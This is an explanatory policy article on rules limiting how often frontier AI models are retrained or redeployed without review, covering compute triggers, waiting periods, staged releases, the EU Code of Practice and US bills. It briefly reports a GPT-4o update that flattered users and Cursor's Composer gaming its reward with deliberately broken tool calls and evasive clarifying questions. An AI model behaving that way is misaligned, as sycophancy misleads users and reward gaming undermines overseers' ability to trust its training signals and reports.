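# Limits on how often frontier AI models may be retrained or redeployed without review

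## What a model update is and which steps a limit could govern

A limit on retraining or redeployment requires an AI developer to stop for a review, or just wait, before it trains a model further or puts a changed version into use. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by a small number of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It intensified on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. What a limit would cover depends largely on what counts as an update, because the word can mean anything from months of training on thousands of chips to changing one sentence in a model's instructions.

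### From training run to retirement

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Base training, or pretraining, sets most of them by having the model predict text from an enormous collection. The developer saves copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. A rule could require a review before pretraining begins, when the developer has not yet spent the money on it and nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

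Further training makes the text predictor useful. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then sets it tasks and adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. Developers can repeat this on a finished model as often as they like. Here, retraining means any training that changes the weights, from building a new base model to a short round of further training. A review could take place at chosen checkpoints or at the end of each round.

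The next step is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start using the model, including for AI research. This often happens before any release, so a model can be writing code for its successor before it has any customers. People worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same, therefore care more about this step than about the public launch. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November applies to internal deployment.

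Public release makes the model available in apps and through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send it requests. Most developers already plan tests around this step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that nine of twelve published company policies specify when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not.

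After release, the developer keeps changing the model. Putting a changed version into use, inside or outside the company, is called redeployment. Eventually the developer retires the old version. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that it usually gives about two months' notice. For example, it announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4 on 14 April 2026 and switched it off on 15 June. Retirement can also be partial. According to an unofficial list, *AI Model Tracker*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available through the API. There is a case for a review at retirement, though few people think of it as a moment for one. Rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version when a new one misbehaves, works only while the earlier version still exists and can still run.

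### What changes in an update

A model update is any change to a model in use or to what surrounds it. The deepest change is a new base model, followed by further training of an existing one. Outsiders often cannot tell these two apart, because launch notices give a name, a price and some technical limits but seldom identify the training run the model is based on. Further training can look minor and still go badly. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. It had even congratulated someone who said they had stopped their medication.

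The remaining kinds of update do not change the weights. System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, and rewriting them can change a model's tone, its caution or the subjects it will discuss. Tools let a model act as well as write. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in preview in November 2025 and added a computer-use tool in January 2026, which let a model that customers were already using operate software on a screen. Memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. Anthropic extended it across two of its products in August 2026 and left it on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps.

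Safety filters are usually separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block some of them. Turning them off changes the product without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on some contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Developers can also change safeguards quickly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described how the company dropped a hidden restriction on using its new model for AI research one day after launch, probably too soon to have retrained the model.

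A customer can get a different model without asking for one. Since 8 October 2026, software that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash has received Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google reroutes the old name. Neither model's weights changed that day, but every program still using the old name may have started to behave differently.

A consequential update is one that could materially change what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The type of update is a poor guide to whether it is consequential, since adding a browsing tool may matter more than a month of further training. Some updates also reduce risk. On 7 October 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped its hosted agents from fetching web addresses that had not already come up in the session, to make it harder to smuggle data out.

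The best count of such changes comes from *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the Future Society, a civil-society group. The group sorted 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025, into eight types of update. It judged that 4.8% focused on safety and security and that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, though the larger figure is easy to overinterpret.

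The researchers' examples of expansion include Google putting its Gemini app on iPhones, which widens a model's reach without making it more capable. But updated models in the sample scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions, and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning, than the same models at first release.

### Four kinds of rule

A review is an assessment that the developer or an outsider must finish before a step is taken or by a set date. It may rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People often confuse rules that require a review of updates with rules that require only that the developer wait or hold back. A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, can illustrate the difference. It finishes one update on the first of each month and wants to release it that day.

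| Ready on the first of | Update | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| February, May, September, October, December | Round of further training, each raising effective compute 1.2 times | Yes |
| July | New base model, with six times the effective compute of the old one | Yes |
| January, November | New system instructions | No |
| April, August | Browsing tool; memory on by default | No |
| March, June | Tighter safety filters | No |

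Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so that a more efficient method counts as more computation.

A *review trigger* requires a review when some measured change is large enough. Suppose the threshold is four times the effective compute of the last reviewed model. Only the July base model would need review. The browsing tool and the memory feature would not, since they involve no training. Small rounds of training would add up under this rule. If each round multiplied effective compute by 1.2, the eighth in a row would cross the threshold, because 1.2 to the eighth power is about 4.3. If each version were instead compared with the one immediately before it, no number of such rounds would trigger a review.

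A *review cycle* requires reviews on fixed dates. If Larkfield must complete a review every 30 June and 31 December, all twelve updates go out on schedule, and customers use the July model for six months before anyone is obliged to review it. However, the December review covers the tools, the memory and the accumulated training, including changes that no trigger would have measured. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains one such rule, California's requirement that large developers summarise the risks of internal use every three months.

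A *waiting period*, also called a deployment lag, sets a minimum time between a model's completion and a given use of it. A 60-day wait before release would delay Larkfield's six updates with new weights but would not affect the other six. It would not make the delayed updates less frequent, since the rounds finished on 1 September and 1 October would be released on 31 October and 30 November, still about a month apart. A wait does not by itself require any testing. It could also apply only to building successors, as in Amodei's proposal. Larkfield could then sell the July model at once but could not use it to develop the next one until 30 August.

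Only a *numerical cap* limits frequency directly. ("Rate limit" is the general term for a cap by count or by minimum interval, though developers also use it for a cap on the number of requests a customer may send.) If Larkfield were allowed four releases a year, one at the start of each quarter, it would lose eight of its twelve release dates. It would probably still make the same changes, but it would bundle three months of work into each release, and a fault in the bundle would be harder to trace. The filter fix ready in March would have to wait until April unless the rule had an emergency exception, which lets an update go ahead before its normal review or date because delay would do more harm. The new base model would use one of the four releases and, under the cap alone, need no review.

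### How often models change

Public releases have come closer together. In 2025 Google took about eight months to go from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, according to InfoCom's *Νέο AI μοντέλο Gemini 3 από την Google* (2025). In 2026 it released four versions of its faster Flash model, 3.5 to 3.8, between 19 May and 2 September, the last two 20 days apart. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October. Google announced its deprecation seven weeks later, on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

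The gaps between Anthropic's Opus models have also shrunk. The identifiers of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are dated 14 May and 5 August 2025, and Opus 4.5 followed on 24 November, according to Releasebot's *Anthropic API Release Notes*. Those gaps are roughly twelve and sixteen weeks. In 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September, with gaps of six to nine weeks. Across all its models, it made eleven launches from 7 April to 9 November, about one every three weeks.

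The eleven launches were not all advances at the frontier. They include Haiku 5.5, which was tuned for cheap, high-volume work, and a research preview open only by invitation. Developers also choose version numbers partly for marketing reasons.

The larger problem is that launch dates leave out models that a company trains and uses internally but does not release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory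 versions" that it does not intend to release. Anthropic did not say how many. A rule tied to public launches would not have covered Model 2, and a company can also keep training models while it pauses releases. One company's disclosure does not, however, establish how often the industry as a whole updates models internally.

### Four views and what divides them

The first view is that developers should update freely, monitor the results and roll back updates that cause problems. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, gave one reason for this in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025), saying that however much a company tests a model beforehand, nothing replaces having hundreds of millions of people try it in different ways. A second group wants reviews, triggered by the size of a change or held on a fixed schedule. The Future Society's call for scrutiny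 in proportion to the update fits this view. A third group would require a waiting period before a new model is put to certain uses. The fourth view is that rules should limit something other than update frequency, such as how capable a model may become or who may use it. An extreme example is Representative Greg Casar's bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, covered in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

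Amodei's outline combines several of these measures: the wait, risk assessments before training and internal deployment, and independent tests that could lead a government to block a model.

The disagreements are mostly about facts that nobody has fully settled. A review trigger is only as good as the ability to recognise a consequential update before release. A waiting period is justified only if the extra time reveals faults that a shorter test would miss, and if users are not left too long with a worse or less safe model. Any review needs enough qualified people to keep pace with the updates, and any rule needs a way to exempt urgent repairs without exempting everything else. It is also unclear whether an outsider could check what a company does with a model it never releases, and whether the company would keep to the limit if its competitors did not.

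## The case for frequent updates with monitoring and rollback

Supporters of this view accept that updates cause faults, but they think holding updates back causes more. If a developer changes one thing and users start complaining, it knows where to look and what to reverse. Finding the cause is much harder when three months of changes arrive together. Real use also reveals faults that tests miss, and a rule that delays every update also delays repairs.

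OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the idea on a view of progress as continuous. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, lessons from running the current one should help make the next one safe. OpenAI later reported an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which says that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks produced failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This is fair evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss, but because the use was limited and internal, it supports a long internal trial at least as well as it supports quick public release.

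### How a staged release works

In a staged release, also called a canary release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the example of sending 10% of traffic to the new version and raising the share as confidence grows.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, handles 10 million conversations a day. It keeps the old version running and sends a random 1% of conversations, or 100,000 a day, to the new one. Users complain about 2% of conversations with the old version, so Larkfield expects about 2,000 complaints in a day if the new one is no worse. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 44 either way (the standard deviation, √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)).

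Larkfield should also write down a stopping rule before the release, because people who have spent weeks on an update can easily explain away a bad number. It might set the limit at 2,200 complaints, a count that would almost never occur by chance. If complaints reach that limit, Larkfield rolls the 1% back to the old version. If the count stays normal, it raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, and repeats the comparison each time.

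Monitoring and rollback work well for common faults that users dislike. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance of occurring in the first 100,000, and a single occurrence would not noticeably change the number of complaints. Users may also enjoy a fault, as with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Rollback restores the earlier model but does not remove notes that the new version saved in a user's chat memory or code that it wrote into a customer's product.

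### What the software surveys found

The evidence cited most often for this view comes from ordinary software. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used survey data from 2014 to 2017, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* notes. The data came from DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the book reports that teams that needed outside approval, such as from a committee called a change advisory board, released more slowly and less often and took longer to recover from failures. The share of their changes that failed was no lower. The book concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

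DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) revisited the question in a survey of almost 1,000 people. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the reasoning behind this view, that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. One sentence in the report, taken literally, links heavy approval with lower failure rates, but the next paragraph contradicts it, so it is probably a slip. The best teams in the sample released several times a day and typically reported that 0–15% of changes failed, compared with 46–60% for the worst teams, which released between once a month and once every six months.

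The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four measures DORA used to rank teams, release frequency and the time from finished code to release, measure speed. A team that has to wait for a board will tend to score badly on both even if the board catches every fault. The result on failures matters more here, but it is only an absence of evidence. DORA also scored failure rates in six broad bands, the best of which runs from 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 12% to 6% would not have changed its team's band.

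The survey's design also limits what anyone can conclude from it. DORA questioned people at one point in time about their own workplaces. It found them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, which DORA admits probably limited the sample to organisations familiar with DevOps, which joins development with operations and favours frequent release. Such a survey can show that heavy approval and poor performance occur together, but not which came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would produce a similar correlation even if the approvals did no harm. Fragile old systems might also cause both more failures and more approval boards. DORA checked for effects of industry, company size and experience, but that would not rule this out.

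Later surveys complicated the link between speed and stability. The analyst firm RedMonk (2024) pointed out that DORA's medium group of teams had a lower failure rate than its high group in 2024, although DORA maintained that the correlation still held within each group. DX (2024) noted that this left DORA with an awkward choice about whether releasing often or failing less should count as better performance. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), with nearly 5,000 respondents, found that people who relied more on AI reported both faster delivery and more instability. DORA also tested whether heavier AI use reduced the harm from unstable releases, as it might if teams could ship fixes sooner, and found no evidence that it did.

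The FCA had company records, which are better evidence than recollections, of more than a million changes from 2019, and its main metrics came from 23 financial firms. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes, but firms label changes major because they are risky, so the difference does not show that size itself causes failure. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. They may still help, because teams may prepare more carefully when they expect a review. Other results weaken the case for frequent releases. Firms that did more of their work by DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion. Firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more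 than a year did better than those with newer ones.

The same researchers still want someone to check changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change, that automated tests run continuously, that high-risk changes get additional scrutiny, and that the normal process be fast enough for emergencies. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with better availability, while sending every change to a board does not. Their objection to slow outside approval of every change is not an argument against reviewing the riskiest changes to a frontier model.

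A small update to a model may be as easy to reverse as a small update to a program, but it is much harder to understand. A programmer can read a ten-line change and say roughly what it will do. A short round of further training can adjust weights throughout a model, and nobody can work out the effect by reading the changed weights.

### Products retrained several times a day

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its Tab model very often. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on the suggestions that users accept and reject, using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns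 zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model earns the most by showing a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The version that Cursor made the default in September 2025 offered 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The method needs data from the same model that Cursor is training. Once the company adjusts the weights, its existing data comes from the previous version, so it has to release the new version to users to collect more. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. A compulsory wait of even a day between versions would make this method impractical.

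Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a more capable model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests and deploys the new checkpoint if they show no significant decline. When Cursor compared versions, Composer's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

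No person or committee could review each of these updates. If a company deploys a new checkpoint every five hours, it will have deployed more than thirty others by the time a reviewer has spent a week on one. A reviewer could examine the update process instead: which behaviour training rewards, what the automated tests cover, and what would make the company stop updating the model. The tests should also compare each version with one from about a month earlier, because small declines can add up unnoticed.

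Composer also shows what monitoring can catch. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that models find it harder to cheat real users than a simulation, and that each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. That is probably right for faults that annoy programmers, but code with a hidden security hole may please users as much as sound code, at least until someone exploits it.

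Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer, Moonshot. Even so, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings in a comparison of coding agents. A developer could therefore plausibly retrain a model several times a day even when that model competes with frontier models at some kinds of work.

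### Karnofsky's argument for early release and iteration

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) makes an argument much like this one. Nobody yet knows how to manage the risks of advanced AI well, and learning how could take decades. Karnofsky thinks it unrealistic to halt development for that long and equally unappealing to let it continue without restrictions in the meantime. He therefore wants companies to adopt rough rules early, notice what goes wrong and revise them, much as they do with products. His main example is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a particular dangerous capability, the company will have specific protections in place. Google DeepMind took this approach with its Frontier Safety Framework, which it published in early 2024 and described as exploratory.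 Karnofsky suggests that critics worry less about the rigour of such documents and more about how often companies revise them.

Karnofsky's argument concerns risk management practices, and he does not say that companies should release models early. His reasoning applies to models when mistakes are easy to correct, as with Tab's suggestions, but it applies poorly to the worst risks. In his own example, solid evidence would help in judging how much AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but he warns that it may be unobtainable until systems that clearly pose the risk already exist, "at which point the risks may be significant". His argument is also compatible with limits on updates, since a government could adopt a crude waiting period now, see what drawbacks it has and what problems it catches, and then adjust it.

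### Harm that rollback cannot undo

Rollback is very effective against harm that builds up over time. If a faulty update gives bad answers at a steady rate, catching it in one hour instead of twenty-four prevents about 96% of the damage. Rollback is less effective against a stolen model, a completed cyberattack or a published weapon design, because one event can do most of the harm. Thieves keep their copy of the weights whatever the developer does afterwards, and they can train the safeguards out of it. Withdrawing a model does not restore a hospital's wiped records or delete a weapon design from the computers of people who have saved it.

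Staged release is of limited help here. If Larkfield assigns 1% of accounts at random to a new version, an attacker with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting access to it. Starting with Larkfield's own staff or vetted customers would be safer, but they are the people least likely to reveal how the model holds up against deliberate misuse.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's account of iterative deployment set a burden of proof that subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If such evidence comes mainly from use, that standard would block few models before release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned the assumption that progress is continuous, arguing that AI development has already included sudden jumps. After a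 jump, developers may learn little about the new model from experience with the old one.

Defenders of frequent updates argue that a thief can steal the weights from the developer's servers as soon as training ends, so better security matters far more than a later launch date. They add that reviews miss things, so even a model that has passed a long review can cause irreversible harm, and that slow updates leave known weaknesses open for longer. These are good arguments against slowing every update, but they fail when a new model may be the first to have some severe capability, because monitoring starts only once people are using the model, which may be too late to prevent the first serious misuse. For that kind of update, the developer has to look for the capability before anyone outside can use it. The developer can still release filter fixes and minor changes of tone as often as it likes,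 provided it can tell beforehand which updates might add a severe capability.

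## The case for review by size of change or by the calendar

Supporters of this view want a rule that separates harmless updates from dangerous ones, so that developers can release the harmless ones quickly. Small changes would go out with a light check or none, while large changes would wait for an assessment. Most supporters also want a deadline for review regardless of what has changed, because some changes are hard to measure and others are too small to attract attention until many have built up.

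The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or take it to new platforms. Minor performance improvements would get a simplified assessment or an exemption, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The group points out that substantial changes to aircraft and medical devices already lead to targeted reassessment.

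By The Future Society's figures, about 87 of the updates it studied could raise systemic risk, and they came from five companies in sixteen months. If all of them needed a comprehensive assessment, each company would have to complete about one a month. The group accepts that the hard part is defining and measuring changes so that a big jump in capability is not treated as a minor update. It calls for clear thresholds, but its article does not give a number.

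A periodic review can catch some risks that a trigger based on a model's training would miss. A model can become more dangerous without any update, for example when outsiders find a better way around its safeguards or build software that lets it work unattended for longer. But a fixed schedule does not respond to events, which is how Larkfield's new base model could go six months without a review. The main argument for using both triggers and scheduled reviews is that they miss different things.

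### How small updates add up

The best-known company trigger came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The first version, from 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months in any case. From October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or once six months of further training and similar improvements had accumulated since that model. OpenAI's draft framework of 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase. These thresholds were probably rough judgments, since they ranged from twofold to sixfold.

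The version a change is measured from matters at least as much as the size threshold. Suppose Larkfield releases ten updates in a row, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.3. A rule with a threshold above 1.3 that compares each version only with the previous one would never require a review, yet the tenth update would have about 13.8 times the effective compute of the original (1.3^10).

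If the rule compares each version with the last reviewed model, the total rises to 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9, 3.7 and then 4.8, so the sixth update triggers a review. The count then restarts from the sixth version. In general, a fourfold trigger is reached after ln 4 ÷ ln *g* updates, rounded up, where *g* is the gain from each update. When *g* is 1.3, the result is 5.3, which rounds up to six.

The table shows when Larkfield would first owe a review if it released one update a month under a fourfold trigger.

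| Gain per monthly update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last reviewed model | Last reviewed model, plus a six-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Never | After 15 months | After 6 months |
| 1.3 times | Never | After 6 months | After 6 months |
| 2 times | Never | After 2 months | After 2 months |
| 5 times | After 1 month | After 1 month | After 1 month |

Ordinary monthly training produces this pattern even if Larkfield isn't trying to avoid the rule. But comparing each version only with its predecessor also gives developers an incentive to split a big update into smaller ones. A cumulative baseline, which measures change from the last reviewed model, removes that incentive. It also limits the difference between an unreviewed model and the last reviewed one, here to a factor of just under four. The six-month limit matters most for slow, steady improvement,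 which would otherwise go more than a year without a review.

The cumulative total can still be wrong. If Larkfield estimates each gain at 1.235 when the true figure is 1.3, an error of 5%, and multiplies its estimates together, the estimated total will not reach four until the seventh update, when the true total is about 6.3. Testing the new model directly against the reviewed one would stop the errors from compounding.

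A compute trigger is also harder to apply when models derive from one another. Developers often train several versions from one checkpoint, and they sometimes train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). The small model may acquire much of the larger model's ability with little training of its own. A workable rule therefore has to specify which earlier models count, and it should count the larger model if nobody has reviewed it. Effective compute also leaves out tools, memory and safety filters, and even a short round of training can sometimes change a model's behaviour a great deal. A compute trigger is best treated as one of several reasons for a review.

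### The European Code of Practice

The EU has the most detailed rules on updates. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working-group chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

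A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the model again. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. In the report, it must justify its decision and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful for updates because the company must write down in advance what would make it reconsider.

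The company must do a new assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples in the Code of Practice include further training after the initial run, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and better test methods. The company must finish both the assessment and the updated report before it offers a deliberate change on the market. For other causes, such as a newly discovered weakness, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

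These triggers are much broader than a compute threshold. They could cover Larkfield's browsing tool, which involves no training. They are also cumulative in principle, because the company has to ask whether the last report's reasoning still holds for the current model, with all the changes made since. The weak point is the word "materially". The company decides first whether it applies, and the AI Office may learn of a borderline case only if something goes wrong.

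Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose. They may define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power used per answer, or what the model has the means to do. Automated tests are enough, and a worrying result can lead to a deeper or full assessment. Signatories must explain and justify their trigger points in their safety frameworks, but the Code sets no numerical value for any of them. The lighter evaluations continue throughout the model's life, including before anyone outside the company can use it.

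As a backstop, a signatory must update the report at least every six months for any model among its most capable on the market. There are exceptions for a model that has not changed, for one that the company will surpass with a more capable release in less than a month, and for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The one-month exception probably does little harm, even for companies that constantly replace their best model, because each replacement needs its own full assessment before it reaches the market.

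A company can skip the six-month update for a similarly safe or safer model. A model qualifies, for a given risk, by comparison with a "safe reference model". The company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that the company could expect to raise the risk materially. A qualifying model also does not need independent outside evaluators, and the company does not have to publish a summary of its report.

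A version of the splitting problem arises here too. Suppose Larkfield treats a one-point gain on a biology benchmark as minor. If each version could serve as the reference for the next, ten updates could add ten points without the company losing the relief. The Code of Practice appears to prevent this, because a reference model must either have completed the full assessment and had its report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. A version that used the relief to skip parts of the assessment should not qualify, although the Code would be stronger if it explicitly excluded such versions.

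Under the alternative for older models, a reference model may never have gone through the Code's process. The company must still know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This loophole will matter less over time, because a new frontier model will usually outscore any model from before July 2025.

The Code also gives at least 20 business days, nearly a month of work, as an appropriate period for most evaluations. If Larkfield had to start from nothing each time, it could barely test one monthly update before the next was ready. But the Code lets companies reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so how often a signatory can release consequential updates depends a great deal on how much old evidence it can honestly reuse.

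### Changes to another company's model

Many firms build products by retraining somebody else's model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵. When the firm cannot find out how much computation the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

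The one-third test is easy to apply, but it measures the wrong thing for safety, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the computation originally used to train it. Regulators would also need to add successive rounds of training together, since a firm that used 10% of the original computation in each of four rounds would reach 40% without passing a third in any one round. The Commission does not apply the test to the original developer. It treats that company's later training as part of the same model's life, and the AI Act's continuing duties apply to that training.

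### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any training after the original run. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

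The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report. The same update could therefore require a report from one company but not from another. A company can also compare each version only with the one before it, which would bring back the splitting problem.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the definition to developers, who know what their training does and can revise a poor definition faster than a legislature can. But they also gain from a narrow definition. And because the report may appear at launch, outsiders could have no time to object to the update before people are using it.

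New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for disclosure and incident reports. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast also reports that Illinois will be the first state to require developers to have an outside auditor check every year that they have followed its safety rules, starting in 2028.

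If a company releases a model every few weeks, most of the year's updates will have been in use for months by the time an annual audit takes place, and some will already have been replaced. But the auditor can look at the whole year's decisions together, which is a good way to find out whether the company applied its definition of a substantial change consistently or kept deciding that each update fell just below it.

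### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The most elaborate American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It combines a report on each substantial update with periodic outside review, and its requirements increase with the developer's size.

Any frontier model developer would have to publish a report by the time it deployed a new or substantially modified model. A developer that had taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years would also need an annual audit. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

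The bill adds a licensed assessor, called an independent verification organisation, for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The assessor would judge whether the framework and the company's protections were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. This goes further than auditing whether a company follows its framework, since the framework itself may be weak. The assessor would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months.

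If new capabilities or material changes to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have to file an extra report within seven days of reaching that conclusion, rather than wait for the next scheduled date. The Commerce Department could also order an assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk, including after a substantial modification. This off-schedule review is probably the best feature of the design, because an independent body with continuing access could respond to an update that the developer had classed as minor.

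The definition of a substantial modification is less satisfactory. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, "that necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". This is nearly circular, because the definition is meant to determine when a new assessment is necessary. It also concerns deployment, so training that made a model much more capable without changing its features or access might not count. Yet elsewhere the bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that training does count. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, and it could settle the question by measuring change from the last assessed model.

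One provision of the bill does cover later changes to a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the original's weights, so a developer could not avoid it by retraining and renaming the model.

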